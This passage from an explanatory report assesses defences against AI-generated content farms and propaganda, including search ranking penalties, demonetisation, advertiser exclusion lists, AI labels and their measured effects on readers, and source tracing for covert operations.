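A platform can therefore catch some material whose publisher removed the label. But when plain text has lost its metadata, the platform must rely on a user's declaration or on detection software, which makes mistakes. The rules apply only to services in China, so they don't require X or Facebook to label posts from Chinese influence operations.

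### Search engines

In March 2024 Google changed its spam policy to cover "scaled content abuse", meaning large numbers of pages that offer visitors little value and exist mainly to manipulate search rankings. The policy applies whether people or machines write the pages. It suits slop well because Google does not need to prove that AI wrote an article or that its claims are false.

Google introduced a rule against buying expired web addresses to exploit their old reputation. It covers someone who takes over a defunct newspaper's address and fills the site with worthless articles, but does not clearly cover a company that buys a newspaper still in publication.

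Google said in April 2024 that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. That figure combines the effects of new spam rules and changes to ranking, and outsiders can't check it without Google's data. Graphite's study found relatively few AI-generated articles in Google's results in June 2025, but it had no comparable figure from before March 2024. The levelling-off of new AI articles in early 2025 is also consistent with Google's changes having worked, though other explanations are possible.

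Jean-Marc Manach found that Google's Discover feed was still recommending many AI-generated sites in France more than a year after the policy change. A site that does badly in ordinary search can still earn money if another Google product sends it readers.

Search penalties are also less useful against propaganda that spreads through social media or appears in an established outlet. The Iranian operators, for example, placed articles by invented journalists in real publications and relied on those publications' search rankings.

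### Cutting off the money

Social media companies have tightened the rules on what they pay for. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that repetitive or mass-produced videos do not qualify for a share of advertising income. The same month, Meta said that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reused other people's work would temporarily lose access to its payment schemes. Both rules target repetition or copying, and creators can still earn money from original work made with AI. Neither rule affects websites that earn their income from advertising networks.

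Advertisers can use exclusion lists to keep their ads off certain websites. NewsGuard supplies its list of AI content farms to advertising platforms such as The Trade Desk, where software can rule out a listed site before bidding for space on it. The company has shown that well-known brands advertised on such sites, but that doesn't show how much income the sites lose because of the list.

Even if Manach has also identified every site on the list, the list covers less than a quarter of the sites he has found in French and English.

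A boycott would also have to be nearly complete to make unchecked articles unprofitable. In the earlier example, an article from Gemini cost a tenth of a cent and a site earned $2 per thousand views. If a boycott removed 90% of that income, the article would still pay for itself after five views. An operator with 36,000 articles would need about 680,000 views, or 19 per article, to recover the first month's $136, which includes the cost of creating the site. Some sites would not get that many views, but those that got more would still make a profit.

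A boycott on this scale would not make it worthwhile to check articles either. Exclusion lists can make unchecked articles less profitable, but checked articles would still cost much more to produce. A checked article that still earned the full $2 per thousand views would need 1,250 views to cover its cost, compared with five for an unchecked article under the boycott.

Some operators don't depend on advertisers at all. Search specialists can earn money by selling links, and propagandists have sponsors.

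### What labels do to readers

Labelling an article as AI-written may make readers more careful, but the label only describes how the article was made, and readers want to know whether to believe it.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of labelling headlines as AI-generated in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Many participants seemed to assume that AI had done all the work.

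Readers' suspicion of AI-labelled content has some basis. Russell and colleagues found many more errors in newspaper articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated than in those it had labelled human-written, so an accurate AI label may be some guide to reliability. But most of the AI-generated articles had no detected errors, and a label would have cast doubt on those too.

Labels may also do little to make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages shifted support by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that AI had written the messages did not significantly change this effect, although nearly everyone believed the label. One explanation for the contrast with Altay and Gilardi's results is that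 readers can judge an argument's reasons for themselves, without having to trust the source as they do with a headline.

If honest publishers disclose their use of AI and propagandists don't, readers may come to trust the propagandists' unlabelled pages more. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made unmarked false headlines seem more accurate. This is only indirect evidence about AI labels.

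Freshfields reports that in tests of the EU's label icons, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice. Even a well-designed label, however, does not show whether the content is accurate.

Ratings of whole sources are closer to what readers need because they describe a publisher's record. Aslett and colleagues (2022) tested such ratings in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*. They asked a random selection of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which displays ratings beside links in search results and social media feeds. On average, the ratings did not measurably improve the quality of the news people read or make them less likely to believe false claims. The ratings may have helped the small group who read the most unreliable news.

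Even that benefit depends on someone having rated the site, and an operator can create a new site much faster than an analyst can examine its record.

### Matching the defence to the publisher

The best place to act depends on what the publisher needs and who can observe it.

| Publisher | Most promising defence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Careless commercial site | Lower rankings in search and recommendation feeds, with less advertising income | Sites that sell links, and new sites that no list includes |
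| Covert operation using a closed model | The developer's investigations, shared with social media companies | Operators who change models or place articles in real outlets |
| Covert operation using an open-weight model | Tracing accounts, websites and funding, and checking authors independently | Careful operators who leave few traces |

Careless commercial publishers need traffic, so a change in ranking can affect thousands of them at once without anyone having to prove intent. Article 50 adds some pressure on companies that have a known owner and do business in the EU. It is much less likely to affect an anonymous operator with hundreds of websites, because a regulator would first have to find them.

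Covert users of closed models leave records with the developer. These records are most useful when the developer looks for patterns across many requests and shares its findings. Watermarks could help confirm a suspicion that ChatGPT wrote a long article, but they would rarely help with short comments or heavily edited articles.

When an operation runs open-weight models, investigators have to rely on evidence that doesn't come from the model's developer, as Recorded Future did with CopyCop. Social media companies can still remove accounts that behave suspiciously, and editors can contact a supposed expert's university before publishing an article. These checks take more effort than running a detector, but they also work when a person wrote the text.
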